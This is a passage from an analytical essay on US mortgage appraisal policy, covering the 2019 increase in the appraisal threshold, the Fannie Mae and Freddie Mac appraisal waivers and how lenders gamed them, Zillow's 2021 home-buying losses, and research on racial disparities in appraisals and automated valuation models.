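The National Association of Realtors' *Letter to OCC, FDIC, and Fed Reserve Regarding the Residential Appraisal Threshold* (2019) agreed that the threshold needed a review but opposed a broad increase that ignored differences between local markets. Another commenter counted only 17 metropolitan areas where the median single-family home cost more than $400,000. Some commenters suggested basing the threshold on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's loan limits for each area. The agencies said that this would add burden and complexity. That answer is not very convincing, because banks that sell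 loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already have to follow those limits.

### Why the consumer bureau agreed

The increase also needed the agreement of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Its director, Kathleen Kraninger, agreed in August 2019 in the CFPB's *Concurrence under section 1112(b) of FIRREA* (2019). She gave three main reasons: evaluations would save consumers money overall, other rules still protected them, and banks often ordered appraisals even when they did not have to.

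The first and third reasons conflict, because a buyer saves money only if the bank uses an evaluation instead of an appraisal, and the buyer then loses the protection of an appraisal.

The CFPB wrote in a footnote that a primary benefit of appraisals comes from contract clauses that help buyers renegotiate when the appraisal is below the agreed price. It acknowledged that buyers who got only an evaluation would probably lose this benefit under standard contracts. Contracts could include a similar clause for evaluations, but none had appeared in the market under the $250,000 threshold. The banking agencies said they were not aware of any such problem.

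The bureau did not estimate the value of this loss, but earlier research allows a rough calculation. In the data of Calem and colleagues, 6.4% of appraisals were below the contract price. Fout and Yao found that a low appraisal raises the chance of a price cut by 43 percentage points. If both figures hold for purchases generally, appraisals lead to an extra price cut in about 2.8% of them.

If an evaluation costs half as much as a $450 appraisal, it saves the buyer $225. Buyers as a group would lose more than they saved if the extra price cuts they gave up averaged more than about $8,200, or 2% of the price of a $400,000 home. Cuts of that size are plausible, since most low appraisals were up to 5% below the price. If bank staff prepare the evaluation at no charge, the saving is $450 and the break-even cut is about $16,400. The saving to buyers is therefore less certain than the bureau's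 letter suggests, although sellers keep the money from any price cut that buyers lose.

### What a price index leaves out

Indexing a threshold to house prices keeps the exempt share of homes roughly steady, which is sensible if the original share was right, but it does not measure how much risk an inspection removes. The break-even rule compares an inspection's cost with the losses it prevents, so higher house prices alone do not justify raising the limit. If appraisal fees follow consumer prices, the most relevant figure in the agencies' table is $429,240, and $400,000 is reasonably close to it. But that comparison supports $400,000 only if $250,000 was the right limit in 1994, which nobody had shown.

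Basing the limit on the market's low point does not protect banks from the next fall in prices. A bank relying on the dollar threshold can lend $390,000 on a $410,000 house without an appraisal, even though a 5% fall in prices would wipe out the borrower's stake. It would need an appraisal to lend $410,000 on an $820,000 house, where the price could fall by half before the loan exceeded the home's value. A maximum loan-to-value ratio (LTV) for exempt loans would have addressed this risk more directly. In the 2017 review, commenters had suggested using LTV, but the final rule contains no analysis of it.

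Supporters of a further increase, such as the one to $625,000 that bank groups proposed in 2026, can again point to years of experience with the current limit. But regulators would need to know losses by loan size and by type of valuation to learn much from that experience, and the 2019 rule did not require banks to report either breakdown.

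## Appraisal waivers at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2016 to 2021

In March 2017, bank regulators told Congress that they would keep their $250,000 threshold. Fannie Mae had recently begun to waive appraisals on homes worth almost $1 million, and Freddie Mac was about to follow. The two companies (the Enterprises) needed only the approval of their own regulator, FHFA, not the written finding of safety that Congress requires of bank regulators. Within about four years, nearly half of the loans they bought had no appraisal.

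### A database of appraisals

Both companies had waived some appraisals since around 2000, with the help of an AVM. In the 2010s they also became able to look up earlier appraisals of the same house. In 2010 FHFA told them to agree on a standard electronic format for appraisals and build a shared portal to collect them. Since March 2012, lenders have had to upload the appraisal for every single-family loan before either company buys the loan. By September 2018 the portal had received more than 29 million appraisals.

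FHFA's first aim was to catch bad appraisals before the Enterprises bought the loans. The portal checks each appraisal automatically and warns the lender if something looks wrong. But *FHFA's Oversight of the Enterprises' Use of Appraisal Data* (2014), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that lenders could ignore most of the warnings. The Enterprises had set all 166 of the warnings they had designed individually to "automatic override", which let lenders sell a loan without responding.

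Between January and June 2013, Fannie Mae spent $13 billion on more than 56,000 loans whose appraisals had triggered warnings about possible breaches of its rules. Those appraisals were about 7.5% of the ones lenders submitted with loans it bought in that period. Between June and September 2013, Freddie Mac spent $6.7 billion on 29,000 loans whose appraisals had triggered warnings, which were more than a fifth of appraisals. In about 25,000 of those cases, Freddie Mac's own AVM had failed to produce a value, sometimes because the system was down. In the other 4,000 or so, the warning was that the appraisal might be too high for the local market.

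The Enterprises told the auditors that they needed time to find out how many warnings were false alarms, and that they did not want to burden lenders. The auditors were not persuaded, since Fannie Mae had already run more than 23,500 tests and a six-month pilot. But the audit gives the Enterprises some support, because only two of the 25 appraisers the portal identified as suspended had been suspended when they did the work. The portal checked their licences as of the day the lender uploaded the appraisal, which could be months after the work was done. If every such warning had blocked a loan, most of the blocks would have been mistaken.

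But one of the two suspended appraisers had produced misleading appraisals, the other had committed gross misconduct, and the Enterprises had bought loans that relied on their work. The auditors found 13 such loans and alerted the Enterprises, which then found another 10, bringing the total to $3.4 million. The Enterprises could have learned which warnings were reliable by reviewing the loans that triggered them. Freddie Mac instead chose loans for review on other grounds, and Fannie Mae reviewed only a sample, chosen partly on factors such as loan-to-value ratio. FHFA accepted the audit's recommendations. Less than three years later, Fannie Mae started using the same database to decide which homes needed no new appraisal.

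### How a loan gets a waiver

When a lender enters a loan in the Enterprise's underwriting software, the software automatically evaluates it for a waiver, so the lender does not apply for one. The table lists the steps as the FHFA Office of Inspector General described them in 2018.

| Step | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility screen | Loan purpose, LTV, property type and value | The same, with stricter limits on refinancing |
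| Evidence of value | An earlier appraisal of the same house, more than 120 days and less than six years old | An estimate from its AVM, Home Value Explorer, combined with earlier appraisals and other data |
| Check on the evidence | Software called Collateral Underwriter scores the quality of the earlier appraisal | Rules look for homes in poor condition or hard to sell |
| Test of the lender's value | Comparison with the evidence | Comparison with the evidence |
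| If the loan passes | Offer of a waiver | Offer of a waiver |
| If the lender accepts | The lender's figure becomes the value, and the lender gets relief from repurchase | The same |

In the earlier example of a $400,000 purchase with a $320,000 loan, the LTV is 80%, just within the limit. Fannie Mae's software then looks for an earlier appraisal at that address. If the seller bought the house in 2014 with a loan that went to either Enterprise, there is probably one on file. Freddie Mac does not need an earlier appraisal, because its model can value a house from other records. Both companies refuse a waiver if the lender's figure exceeds their own by too much, but neither publishes the margin it allows.

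With Fannie Mae's method, an appraiser has probably been inside the house at some point, which is an advantage. But if the old appraisal was too high, the error can carry over to the new loan. Suppose the house was worth $285,000 in 2014, the appraiser confirmed a contract price of $300,000, and local prices have since risen by a third. Adjusting the old appraisal for the rise gives exactly $400,000, but the house is worth $380,000, so the true LTV is 84%. Fannie Mae guards against this by rejecting old appraisals that Collateral Underwriter flagged as overvalued, according to its guide for lenders. But an overvaluation of 5% would be hard for any model to detect, given the size of models' normal errors.

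Waivers also reduce the supply of recent appraisals that the method relies on, because a waiver adds no new appraisal to replace the old one. Fannie Mae collected many of its appraisals in 2012 and 2013, and officials knew in 2018 that these would soon pass the six-year limit. If an appraiser visited a house in 2015 and the owner refinanced with a waiver in 2019, the house has no usable appraisal by 2022 unless someone has paid for another in the meantime.

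A lender that accepts a waiver offer is no longer responsible for the home's value or condition, except, under Fannie Mae's rules, for its condition after a recent disaster. Fannie Mae advertised this relief as part of a package called "Day 1 Certainty". Waivers probably couldn't work without some relief, because few lenders would skip an appraisal and still guarantee the value. The Enterprise is in effect risking its own money on its software, so it has good reason to choose carefully when to offer a waiver. But the lender, which knows more about the particular house, loses most of its reason to report problems.

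### The limits of 2018

The maximum LTV depended on the loan's purpose. The Freddie Mac limits in the last column come from *Mortgage Appraisal Waivers and Prepayment Speeds*, a 2022 study by FHFA economists Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu.

| Type of loan | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac, 2018 | Freddie Mac, from March 29, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of a main or second home | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Refinancing with little or no cash taken out, main or second home | 90% | 80% | 90% |
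| The same, investment property | 75% | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Cash-out refinancing, main home | 70% | Not eligible | 70% |
| Cash-out refinancing, second home | 60% | Not eligible | 60% |
| Cash-out refinancing, investment property | 60% | Not eligible | Not eligible |

In 2018 both companies also excluded homes worth more than $1 million, buildings with two to four homes, and manufactured homes.

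Limits based on LTV fit the break-even rule for inspections, and a lower limit makes sense for borrowers who take out cash, because they have more to gain from a high value. The 90% limit for ordinary refinancing is harder to defend on those grounds, because no buyer and seller have negotiated the price. The usual defence is that the Enterprise often already bears the risk of the old loan, and a lower monthly payment makes default less likely. *Response to FHFA's Appraisal Waiver RFI*, an unsigned comment letter to the agency, objected that the Enterprises had sold much of the credit risk on their old loans to private investors. When a borrower refinances such a loan, the Enterprise takes on risk it had already sold.

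Appraisers opposed waivers for purchases from the start. In September 2017, about three dozen of their trade groups asked Congress to stop these waivers, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Appraisal Groups Tell Congress to Make GSEs Do Away With Waivers* (2017). The groups argued that purchases were riskier than refinancings and that house prices were at a record high.

At first, hardly anyone used the waivers. In March 2018, Fannie Mae offered one on about 10% of the loans lenders submitted, and lenders accepted about 7% of the offers, or 0.7% of submissions. In January 2018, Freddie Mac offered waivers on 3.7% of submissions, and lenders accepted a quarter of the offers, or 0.9% of submissions. An FHFA official explained that some borrowers preferred an appraisal, which is a little surprising because Freddie Mac estimated that a waiver saved $300 to $700 and seven to ten days.

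The inspector general judged the risks small that year because of this low use and the strict eligibility standards. The inspector general added in the 2018 report that the Enterprises might want to expand their use of waivers, and that FHFA would watch the offer rates. FHFA had approved waivers for purchases because it expected offers to stay below a certain share of purchase loans, but that figure is redacted in the published report.

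### From under 1% to nearly half

The programmes' size soon changed much more than their rules did. The firsttuesday Journal article *How many of your clients are taking advantage of appraisal waivers?* gives figures from the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, for the first months of the pandemic.

| Share of loans with a waiver | March 2020 | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 5% | 10% |
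| Refinancing to change the rate or term | 49% | 63% |
| Cash-out refinancing | 13% | 26% |
| All loans | 24% | 38% |

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another research organisation, put the combined share at 46% in November 2020 and 49% in February 2021, according to Working RE's *Appraisal Waivers*. The share peaked in March 2021.

The share of loans with waivers rose partly because low interest rates set off a wave of refinancing, and waivers were most common on refinance loans. But the share rose within each type of loan too. If the mix of loans had stayed at its average for 2019 to mid-2021, the overall share would still have risen by about 10 percentage points between March and August, instead of 14. Borrowers and appraisers also wanted to avoid meeting indoors, appraisers were busy, and Freddie Mac had raised its limits to match Fannie Mae's. Bosshardt and colleagues found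 that the share of Freddie Mac's cash-out loans with waivers rose from almost zero in March 2020 to about 35% in November.

The increase removed one of the inspector general's two reasons for calling the risks small. The other was still mostly true, since the limits for purchases were the same as in 2018 and Fannie Mae's refinancing limits had not changed. But eligibility limits apply to one loan at a time and don't cap the total. Waivers on purchases doubled in five months without either company having to change its rules for purchase loans or ask anyone's permission.

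The comment letter to FHFA warned that a high volume of waivers can itself create risk. House prices rose quickly in 2020 despite high unemployment, and nobody knew whether they would stay up. When the Enterprises use appraisals from such a period to approve waivers, a temporary rise in prices can distort the valuations behind much of their lending. The letter recommended keeping the share of waivers fairly small and offering fewer when prices were moving sharply. These measures address errors shared by many loans, which LTV limits address only partly.

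Some in the appraisal business objected to the growth in waivers, but the appraiser who writes the Sacramento Appraisal Blog considered them an obvious choice for owners with a lot of equity who were refinancing without taking out cash. The blogger worried about purchases, where a waiver could let a buyer close at a price that an appraiser might have questioned.

### Which loans got waivers, and how they performed

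Bosshardt and colleagues studied about 1.46 million loans, a 10% sample of those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac packaged into securities between January 2019 and July 2021. Generally, fewer than 60% of loans within the loan-to-value (LTV) limits had a waiver. Among these loans, waivers were more common for refinancings, for borrowers with high credit scores and for loans handled by companies that do not take deposits.

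The study was mainly about prepayment, which is when borrowers pay off their loans early, usually by refinancing again. Investors in mortgage securities can lose money if borrowers repay sooner than expected. In 2020, loans with waivers had an annual prepayment rate 6.7 percentage points higher than loans without them. Other characteristics of the loans, borrowers and companies accounted for about 78% of the difference, leaving 1.5 points. Waivers may have caused part of that remainder, because they make refinancing easier. The difference shrank from about April 2021 as fewer borrowers had a reason to refinance.

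The most direct evidence on defaults comes from Freddie Mac. *Lowering Credit Risk* (Karamon and McManus, 2024) compares 3.26 million loans with waivers to 2.28 million that met the eligibility rules but had an appraisal. It follows loans made between 2017 and mid-2023 until December 2023, and counts a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell at least 90 days behind.

| Comparison | With a waiver | With an appraisal | Difference |
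|---|---|---|---|
| Raw default rates | 1.09% | 1.66% | 34% lower |
| After adjusting for measured differences | 1.09% | 1.20% | 8.9% lower |
| The same, ignoring missed payments under pandemic relief | 0.55% | 0.64% | 13.9% lower |

Waiver loans defaulted less often than otherwise similar loans. The adjusted difference was about one loan in a thousand.

The study mainly measures how well Freddie Mac's software picks safe loans, so its result does not show that skipping an appraisal makes a loan safer. The comparison group includes homes that the software considered for a waiver and rejected, along with homes whose lenders turned down a waiver offer. Karamon and McManus also describe the result as the effect of screening.

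Adjusting for credit score, LTV, debt and other measured traits removed about four-fifths of the original gap. Unmeasured traits may well explain much of the rest. The researchers tried to address this in a footnote by using the fact that Freddie Mac's model has no value on file for some homes, which makes a waiver less likely for reasons that might have nothing to do with the borrower. With this method, the estimated benefit fell by 63% and was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the original estimate. The method also assumes that homes the model cannot value are otherwise as safe as the rest, which is doubtful because they are often unusual or in places with few sales.

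Early repayment also makes loans with waivers look safer than they are, because a borrower who has paid off a loan cannot default on it. Among loans made before mid-2020, those with waivers were twice as likely as the others to be paid off early.

Another limitation is that the study measures how often borrowers default but not how much the Enterprise loses when they do. A wrong home value does most of its harm by affecting the size of that loss. Two groups of loans could default at the same rate and cost the Enterprise very different amounts.

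Rising prices would have hidden many overvaluations anyway. On FHFA's national index, house prices rose by more than 17% in 2021 alone, enough to raise the value of a $342,000 house to $400,000. Karamon and McManus acknowledge that rising prices reduced defaults in both groups and that falling prices could change their results.

The Enterprises could have learned more by appraising a random sample of the homes for which they had offered waivers. Karamon and McManus estimate that waivers saved Freddie Mac's borrowers $1.63 billion, at $500 an appraisal. At that price, appraising one in a hundred of those borrowers' homes would have cost about $16 million.

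Supporters of automated valuation also cite work by Laurie Goodman and Jun Zhu of the Urban Institute. Swanson's *Once Considered Inferior, Automated Appraisals Are Helping Stem Default Risk* describes their regressions, which compared refinanced loans with purchase loans of similar measured risk. Among loans made from 2000 to 2009, refinancings to change the rate or term were 51% riskier than purchases, and cash-out refinancings were 96% riskier. For 2010 to 2017, the figures were 11% and 55%. Goodman and Zhu attributed the narrower gaps to better appraisals and the Enterprises' use of AVMs to check them.

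That may be partly right, but Fannie Mae's new waivers began only in December 2016, so the evidence is more about models that check appraisers than about models that replace them. The gap could also have narrowed because of house prices, even if appraisals had not improved. Refinancing relies on an estimate of value with no sale behind it, so inflated estimates would have hurt refinanced loans most when prices collapsed after 2006. Rising prices protected most loans from the later period.

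### The selection effect

All these studies measure how well waivers worked on the loans that came in. People who want a waiver can also respond to the software. If they act on a model's errors only when the errors favour them, this selection effect will make the model wrong more often, and in one direction, on the loans where it is used.

Suppose many owners want to refinance homes that are each worth exactly $400,000. The model is right on average, with a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 10%, and for simplicity the software accepts any value up to the model's estimate. If every owner enters $400,000, half of them get a waiver and all of the accepted values are correct. Now suppose each owner instead finds and enters the highest value the software will accept. Owners whose homes the model overestimates take the waiver, and the others order an appraisal. The accepted values now average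 about $432,000, which is 8% too high, even though the model is still unbiased across all the homes. An owner who borrows 80% of $432,000 has a true LTV of 86%.

Someone who can keep trying different values can easily find the highest one that gets a waiver. If they know the limit is between $400,000 and $480,000, they can enter $440,000, see whether a waiver appears, and then try the middle of the remaining range. Five attempts narrow the range to $2,500. With enough attempts, they can work out the model's estimate, even though each attempt returns only a yes or no.

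Some lenders resubmitted loans repeatedly to try to get a waiver. In *JVM Lending's How Likely Are You to Get an Appraisal Waiver?*, a mortgage company told customers that its analysts would re-run Fannie Mae's software "over and over" to meet the criteria. This can be done honestly, for example by changing the size of the loan or correcting a mistake. In a secondhand, anonymous account, an appraiser described a loan officer who went further during the refinancing boom, submitting the same file up to a dozen times with different savings or home values, and who said it worked 30% to 40% of the time. Fannie Mae warns in its guide that an unusually high number of submissions may be a sign of data manipulation.

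For a purchase, the lender has to enter the contract price and cannot search for a higher value, but it can try the other Enterprise. If a buyer has agreed to pay $400,000 for a house worth $360,000, then under the same assumptions there is about a 13% chance that one model's estimate will be high enough to approve the price. If the lender can try two models with independent errors, the chance that at least one approves is 25%. Real models share much of their data, so the true increase would be smaller. According to the comment letter to FHFA, lenders were looking for whichever Enterprise was more likely to grant a waiver, and were trying to work out the rules so they could seek out eligible borrowers. The bank regulators' guidelines tell banks not to shop among models for a convenient value, but a lender that chooses between the Enterprises gets much the same benefit.

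It is hard to say how often this leads to bad valuations. Waiver loans at Freddie Mac had an average LTV of only 64%, and an owner with that much equity gains little by stating a higher value. If people are exploiting the software, inflated values should appear mostly near the LTVs where a loan becomes cheaper or eligible.

There is some evidence that it does. Mary Cummins, an appraiser in Los Angeles, quotes an AEI study that found "potential gaming" of waivers in refinancing. Loan-to-value ratios clustered at certain percentages even more in loans with waivers than in loans with appraisals. Cummins points out that the borrower, unlike the appraiser, knows exactly what value the loan requires.

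The clustering shows that people choose values to fit the loan, but it doesn't show that the values are too high. An owner who wants to borrow $320,000 at 80% LTV needs a value of $400,000. If the house is worth $430,000, she may still enter $400,000, because a higher figure wouldn't help her and might lose her the waiver. Her loan would be in the cluster, with a true LTV of 74%. Researchers would have to compare the stated values with later sale prices to separate cautious owners from optimistic ones.

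Purchases show a similar pattern. About 40% of purchase loans with an LTV of 76% to 80% had a waiver in July 2024, around three times the share at 71% to 75%, according to AEI figures that the Appraisal Institute's president cited in Valuation Review. She inferred that lenders were using waivers most where the risk was greatest. The contract price fixes the value of a purchase, so a more benign explanation is that some buyers increase their deposit to meet the 80% limit, which would make those loans safer. But the figures still show that the limit affects behaviour, and that the average waiver on a purchase is closer to the limit than the eligibility rules alone would suggest.

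### False data and fraud

A waiver depends on facts that the lender enters, and borrowers can gain by misstating some of them. A landlord who refinanced in 2018 could get a waiver from Fannie Mae at up to 90% LTV by claiming to live in the house, compared with 75% if he told the truth. False claims of this kind were common in the mortgages that lenders sold to private investors before 2008. An appraiser may expose a false claim by finding that a tenant lives in the house, that a supposed single home has been divided into two, or that the kitchen has burned down.

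Neither the inspector general's 2018 report nor Freddie Mac's default study describes a proven case of fraud that relied on a waiver. This offers little reassurance, because such fraud would be hard to detect. In earlier studies, researchers caught dishonest appraisers by comparing several reports on the same house. A loan with a waiver has no report to compare, and nobody has a reason to investigate as long as the borrower pays. Waivers do remove the opportunity for a lender to pressure an appraiser, which the inspector general, citing GAO, listed as an advantage of valuation models.

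An inspection without an appraisal would deal with some of these problems, because someone who visits and photographs the house can see whether it has a second kitchen or a hole in the roof. When a loan relies on property data collection, Fannie Mae also holds the lender responsible for the home's physical characteristics and condition, though still not for its value. An inspection would not help against a borrower who has found the highest value the model will accept.

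### Zillow's losses of 2021

The selection effect is easier to see when a company buys the houses. Zillow, a property website known for its automated valuation, the Zestimate, began buying homes in 2018. It made owners quick cash offers, did light repairs and resold the houses. In February 2021 it started using the Zestimate as its opening offer on some homes. Owners could refuse, and those who knew their house well would tend to accept when the offer was generous.

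With an FSD of 10% and sellers who know exactly what their homes are worth, a company that offers its model's estimate buys half the homes and overpays for them by 8% on average. If it cuts every offer by 5% of the home's value, it buys 31% of the homes and still overpays by 6.4%, because the sellers who remain are those whose homes the model overestimated most. Real sellers are less well informed. If their estimates are as noisy as the model's and independent of it, the average overpayment on uncut offers is 5.6%. Zillow also inspected homes before completing a purchase and charged fees, which would have reduced its losses further.

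Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. In October it stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, citing a backlog of repairs and a shortage of workers. On November 2 it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about 25% of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each home it bought in the third quarter. The home-buying business lost $881 million in 2021.

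Sellers' choices probably explain only part of this. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices several months ahead during a pandemic, and the company's results partly support him. Zillow earned nearly 6% on the homes it sold in the second quarter, when prices rose faster than it expected, but forecast a loss of 5% to 7% for the fourth. If the only problem had been sellers accepting offers when the model overvalued their particular homes, Zillow should have lost money fairly steadily. The swing from profit to loss looks more like the result of an error that affected nearly all its homes at once.

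Zillow may also have overpaid on purpose. The Wall Street Journal reported later that November that Zillow executives, anxious to catch up with their rival Opendoor, had raised offers above what the company's software and analysts recommended. Opendoor bought even more homes than Zillow that quarter and reported no write-down on that scale, which suggests that Zillow's own decisions mattered. But a year later, when prices had begun to fall, Opendoor wrote down its homes by $573 million in one quarter.

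These explanations are compatible, and selection makes the other mistakes worse. When the market slows and a company doesn't lower its offers, they look better than a seller's alternatives, and more sellers accept. Zillow's purchases more than doubled in the quarter when it was overpaying most. A company that watched only its sales volume would have taken this for success. The comment letter to FHFA had suggested watching for the same signal in waivers, since an unusually high acceptance rate, especially on purchases and cash-out loans, might mean that prices no longer reflected values.

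Mortgage lenders are less exposed to valuation errors than Zillow was. The borrower's equity absorbs the first part of any overvaluation, and most borrowers never default, whereas Zillow bore the whole error on every house it bought. But Zillow discovered its mistake within months because it had to resell the homes, while Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac may not learn for years that it accepted an inflated value on a refinancing.

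## Racial disparities in valuations and the federal rule on models, 2020 to 2026

Appraisal waivers spread quickly in 2020, the year racial bias in appraisals made national headlines. Illinois Realtors' *Color and Collateral* traces the attention to a New York Times article about Black homeowners. Some people in the mortgage business saw automation as a remedy because automated valuation requires no contact with the owner. Others warned that models are trained on prices that discrimination may have influenced.

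This debate often runs together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Data that could test it |
|---|---|
| Appraisers value a home lower because of the race of the person living there | Two appraisals of the same house at about the same time, with a different apparent owner for each. Failing that, appraisals for owners of different races in one neighbourhood, with good records of condition |
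| Valuations in minority neighbourhoods are too low | Appraisals and sale prices of the same homes, or prices of near-identical homes in different neighbourhoods |
| Models make larger errors in minority neighbourhoods | Model estimates made before a sale, compared with the sale price |

Any of these could be true without the others. If buyers pay less for houses in a Black neighbourhood, for instance, a fair appraiser and an accurate model will both report the lower price.

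### Low appraisals by neighbourhood

In September 2021, Freddie Mac published a study of more than 12 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2020. The appraisal was below the contract price for 12.5% of homes in majority-Black census tracts and 15.4% in majority-Latino tracts, compared with 7.4% in white tracts. (A census tract is a statistical area, usually with a few thousand residents.) Before adjusting for differences between the homes, the chance of a low appraisal rose by 0.11 percentage points for each additional percentage point of Black residents in a tract. By that estimate, low appraisals are 66% more common in a tract that is half Black than in one with no Black residents.

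The gap is well established, but its cause is unclear. Appraisers may be harsher in minority neighbourhoods. They may also have fewer good comparable sales there to support the price, or buyers there may overpay more often. Appraisers everywhere tend to confirm the contract price, so the gap could also come from extra leniency in white neighbourhoods. An appraiser who raises a $390,000 estimate to match a $400,000 contract price in a white neighbourhood, but reports $390,000 in a minority neighbourhood, has treated the two sellers differently, even though the second report is honest.

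It is also unclear who loses from low appraisals. Zhu, Neal and Young (2024), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, cite research showing that a low appraisal can benefit a buyer who then negotiates a lower price. Fout and Yao found that a low appraisal raises the chance of a price cut by 43 percentage points. If that holds in these neighbourhoods, the 5.1-point gap in low appraisals between Black and white tracts means roughly two extra price cuts per hundred sales. Sellers bear the cost of those cuts, and in a majority-Black neighbourhood many sellers are Black.

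The most recent evidence comes from Baltimore, where the Abell Foundation (2025) found that racial differences in appraisals had narrowed somewhat in recent years. Neighbourhoods with larger non-white populations still had more appraisals below the contract price, and mostly white neighbourhoods had more above it. The public data did not include the size of the gap between appraisal and contract price for individual homes, so an appraisal $500 below the price and one $50,000 below it both counted as low.

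### The owner's race

Refinancing appraisals are better than purchase appraisals for detecting bias against an owner, because the appraiser usually meets the owner and has no contract price to confirm. In a 2022 study, Jake Williamson and Mark Palim of Fannie Mae compared about 1.8 million refinancing appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with AVM values. Relative to those values, appraisals of Black owners' homes were slightly lower on average. Undervaluation had no clear racial pattern. The main difference was that appraisers overvalued white owners' homes more often, especially in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

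That result fits the evidence on inflated appraisals better than it fits the usual account, in which appraisers undervalue Black families' houses. A white owner who gets a generous value may pay a lower interest rate or borrow more, so leniency that favours white owners is still a disparity. But white owners in majority-Black neighbourhoods may have renovated more recently, and if the model lacks data on renovations, an accurate appraisal of such a house would look inflated.

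The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) also used automated valuations to compare Black and white borrowers. According to National Mortgage News' *Automated valuation models may eliminate racial bias in appraisals*, the appraisal gap was 0.7% for refinancings and 0.8% for purchases with race and location removed, and 2.3% and 2.4% with them included. On a $400,000 house, the smaller gap is about $3,000 and the larger about $9,000. Much of the larger gap may therefore reflect where borrowers live more than their race.

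Illinois Realtors found a significant relationship between a borrower's race and the home's appraised value. The same research found that white borrowers were more likely to be refused a loan for lack of collateral if they lived in a tract with more Black or Hispanic residents, which points to the neighbourhood. It called for further work with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's appraisal records. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ambrose and others in which the appraiser's own race made little difference to valuation discounts. This suggests that hiring more Black appraisers would not by itself remove racial disparities in valuations.

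None of these studies rules out discrimination in particular cases. An average gap of 0.7% could come from a small difference on every home or from a 35% undervaluation of one home in fifty. Individual complaints continue. In August 2026, the Justice Department and the lender Rocket told a court they were willing to discuss settling a case about a Black homeowner's appraisal (Martinez, 2026, *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case*).

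### The dispute over a 23% gap

In 2018 the Brookings Institution estimated that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were worth 23% less than equivalent homes in areas with few or no Black residents, a difference of as much as $48,000 a home and $156 billion in total. AEI repeated the analysis in 2021 with more information about borrowers' finances. American Banker's *In Debate Over Appraisal Bias, Rival Researchers Clash Over Key Data* (2023) reports AEI's claim that adding one variable, the borrower's Equifax credit score, reduced the gap to 0.3%.

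The estimate fell to 16% when AEI also compared neighbourhoods with similar incomes, and to 9% when it then replaced nearly all of Brookings' other control variables. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* replied that this result came mainly from discarding every neighbourhood with an income below 70% or above 110% of the metropolitan median. The smaller figures come from comparing middle-class Black neighbourhoods with middle-class neighbourhoods that have few Black residents, which leaves out poor Black areas and rich white ones.

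The credit score makes the larger difference, and whether to include it depends on why it is related to house prices. Better-off people tend to buy better-kept houses near better amenities, and housing data record upkeep and amenities poorly. If the score is a proxy for them, leaving it out exaggerates the effect of race. But if past discrimination lowered both credit scores and house prices in the same places, including the score removes part of what Brookings was trying to measure. More data on houses would help settle this, though more data on borrowers probably would not.

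Both sides were measuring the market value of homes, which is weak evidence about appraisers. *Racial Gap in Home Appraisals Increasing* (Ionescu, 2022) found that homes in white neighbourhoods had values about twice those of comparable homes in communities of color, but this is also weak evidence about appraisers. If appraisers were valuing homes at half of what buyers would pay, almost every purchase appraisal in a majority-Black neighbourhood would be below the contract price. In Freddie Mac's data, one-eighth were, so most of a gap that large must already be in the prices.

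### Model errors in Atlanta and Memphis

The Urban Institute published the first of several papers on AVM errors in December 2020, covering Atlanta, Memphis and Washington. Its main finding, according to the trade publication MReport, was that errors were larger as a percentage of the price in majority-Black neighbourhoods, in large part because sale prices there were lower. *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021) gave the same explanation. *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022) returned to the question, and the 2024 article describes the method in detail.

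For that article, the researchers matched AVM estimates to 62,609 sales of single-family homes made in 2018 in Atlanta and Memphis. They also had a rating of each property's exterior, which CAPE Analytics produced by running image-recognition software on aerial photographs.

| Average in 2018 | Majority-Black neighbourhoods | Majority-white neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| AVM error, ignoring direction, as a share of the sale price | 36.3% | 13.8% |
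| Home value | $127,756 | $329,443 |
| Exterior in poor condition | 45.8% | 34.0% |
| Foreclosures and other distressed sales, as a share of sales | 15.7% | 5.0% |
| Homes sold during the year | 8.8% | 7.5% |

The model's errors went in both directions. On average, its estimates in majority-Black neighbourhoods were about right in Atlanta and only modestly too low in Memphis. In dollars, its errors were smaller in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in white ones. The study is evidence that the model was less precise in majority-Black neighbourhoods, not that it systematically undervalued them.

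The researchers then ran regressions to see how much of the gap other differences could explain. With only the county held constant, the error was 21.0 percentage points larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Controlling for the home's price reduced the gap to 4.8 points. Controls for the variety of homes in the neighbourhood, gentrification, income, size and sales turnover reduced it to 3.6 points, and adding the exterior rating reduced it to 3.5.

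Price therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. However, the sale price is also the denominator of the percentage error. A house that sells unusually cheaply, perhaps because the owner needs money within a week, will have both a low price and a large percentage error, even if the model's estimate was sensible. This exaggerates how much price explains. Controlling for price also hides some of the disparity if prices are low partly because of discrimination. The remaining 3.5 points are small compared with the overall variation in errors, and all the variables together explain only 14% of that variation.

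Zhu and colleagues repeated the audit with gradient-boosted trees, which predicted errors better than the regression did. Majority-Black neighbourhoods were again associated with larger errors, and this label mattered more to the prediction than the exterior rating or the share of distressed sales. To measure the effect of race, they also took homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods, changed only the label to majority-white, and recalculated the predicted error. This doesn't isolate the effect of race as an experiment would, because the label also picks up anything that is correlated with race and missing from the data, such as the condition of the kitchens.

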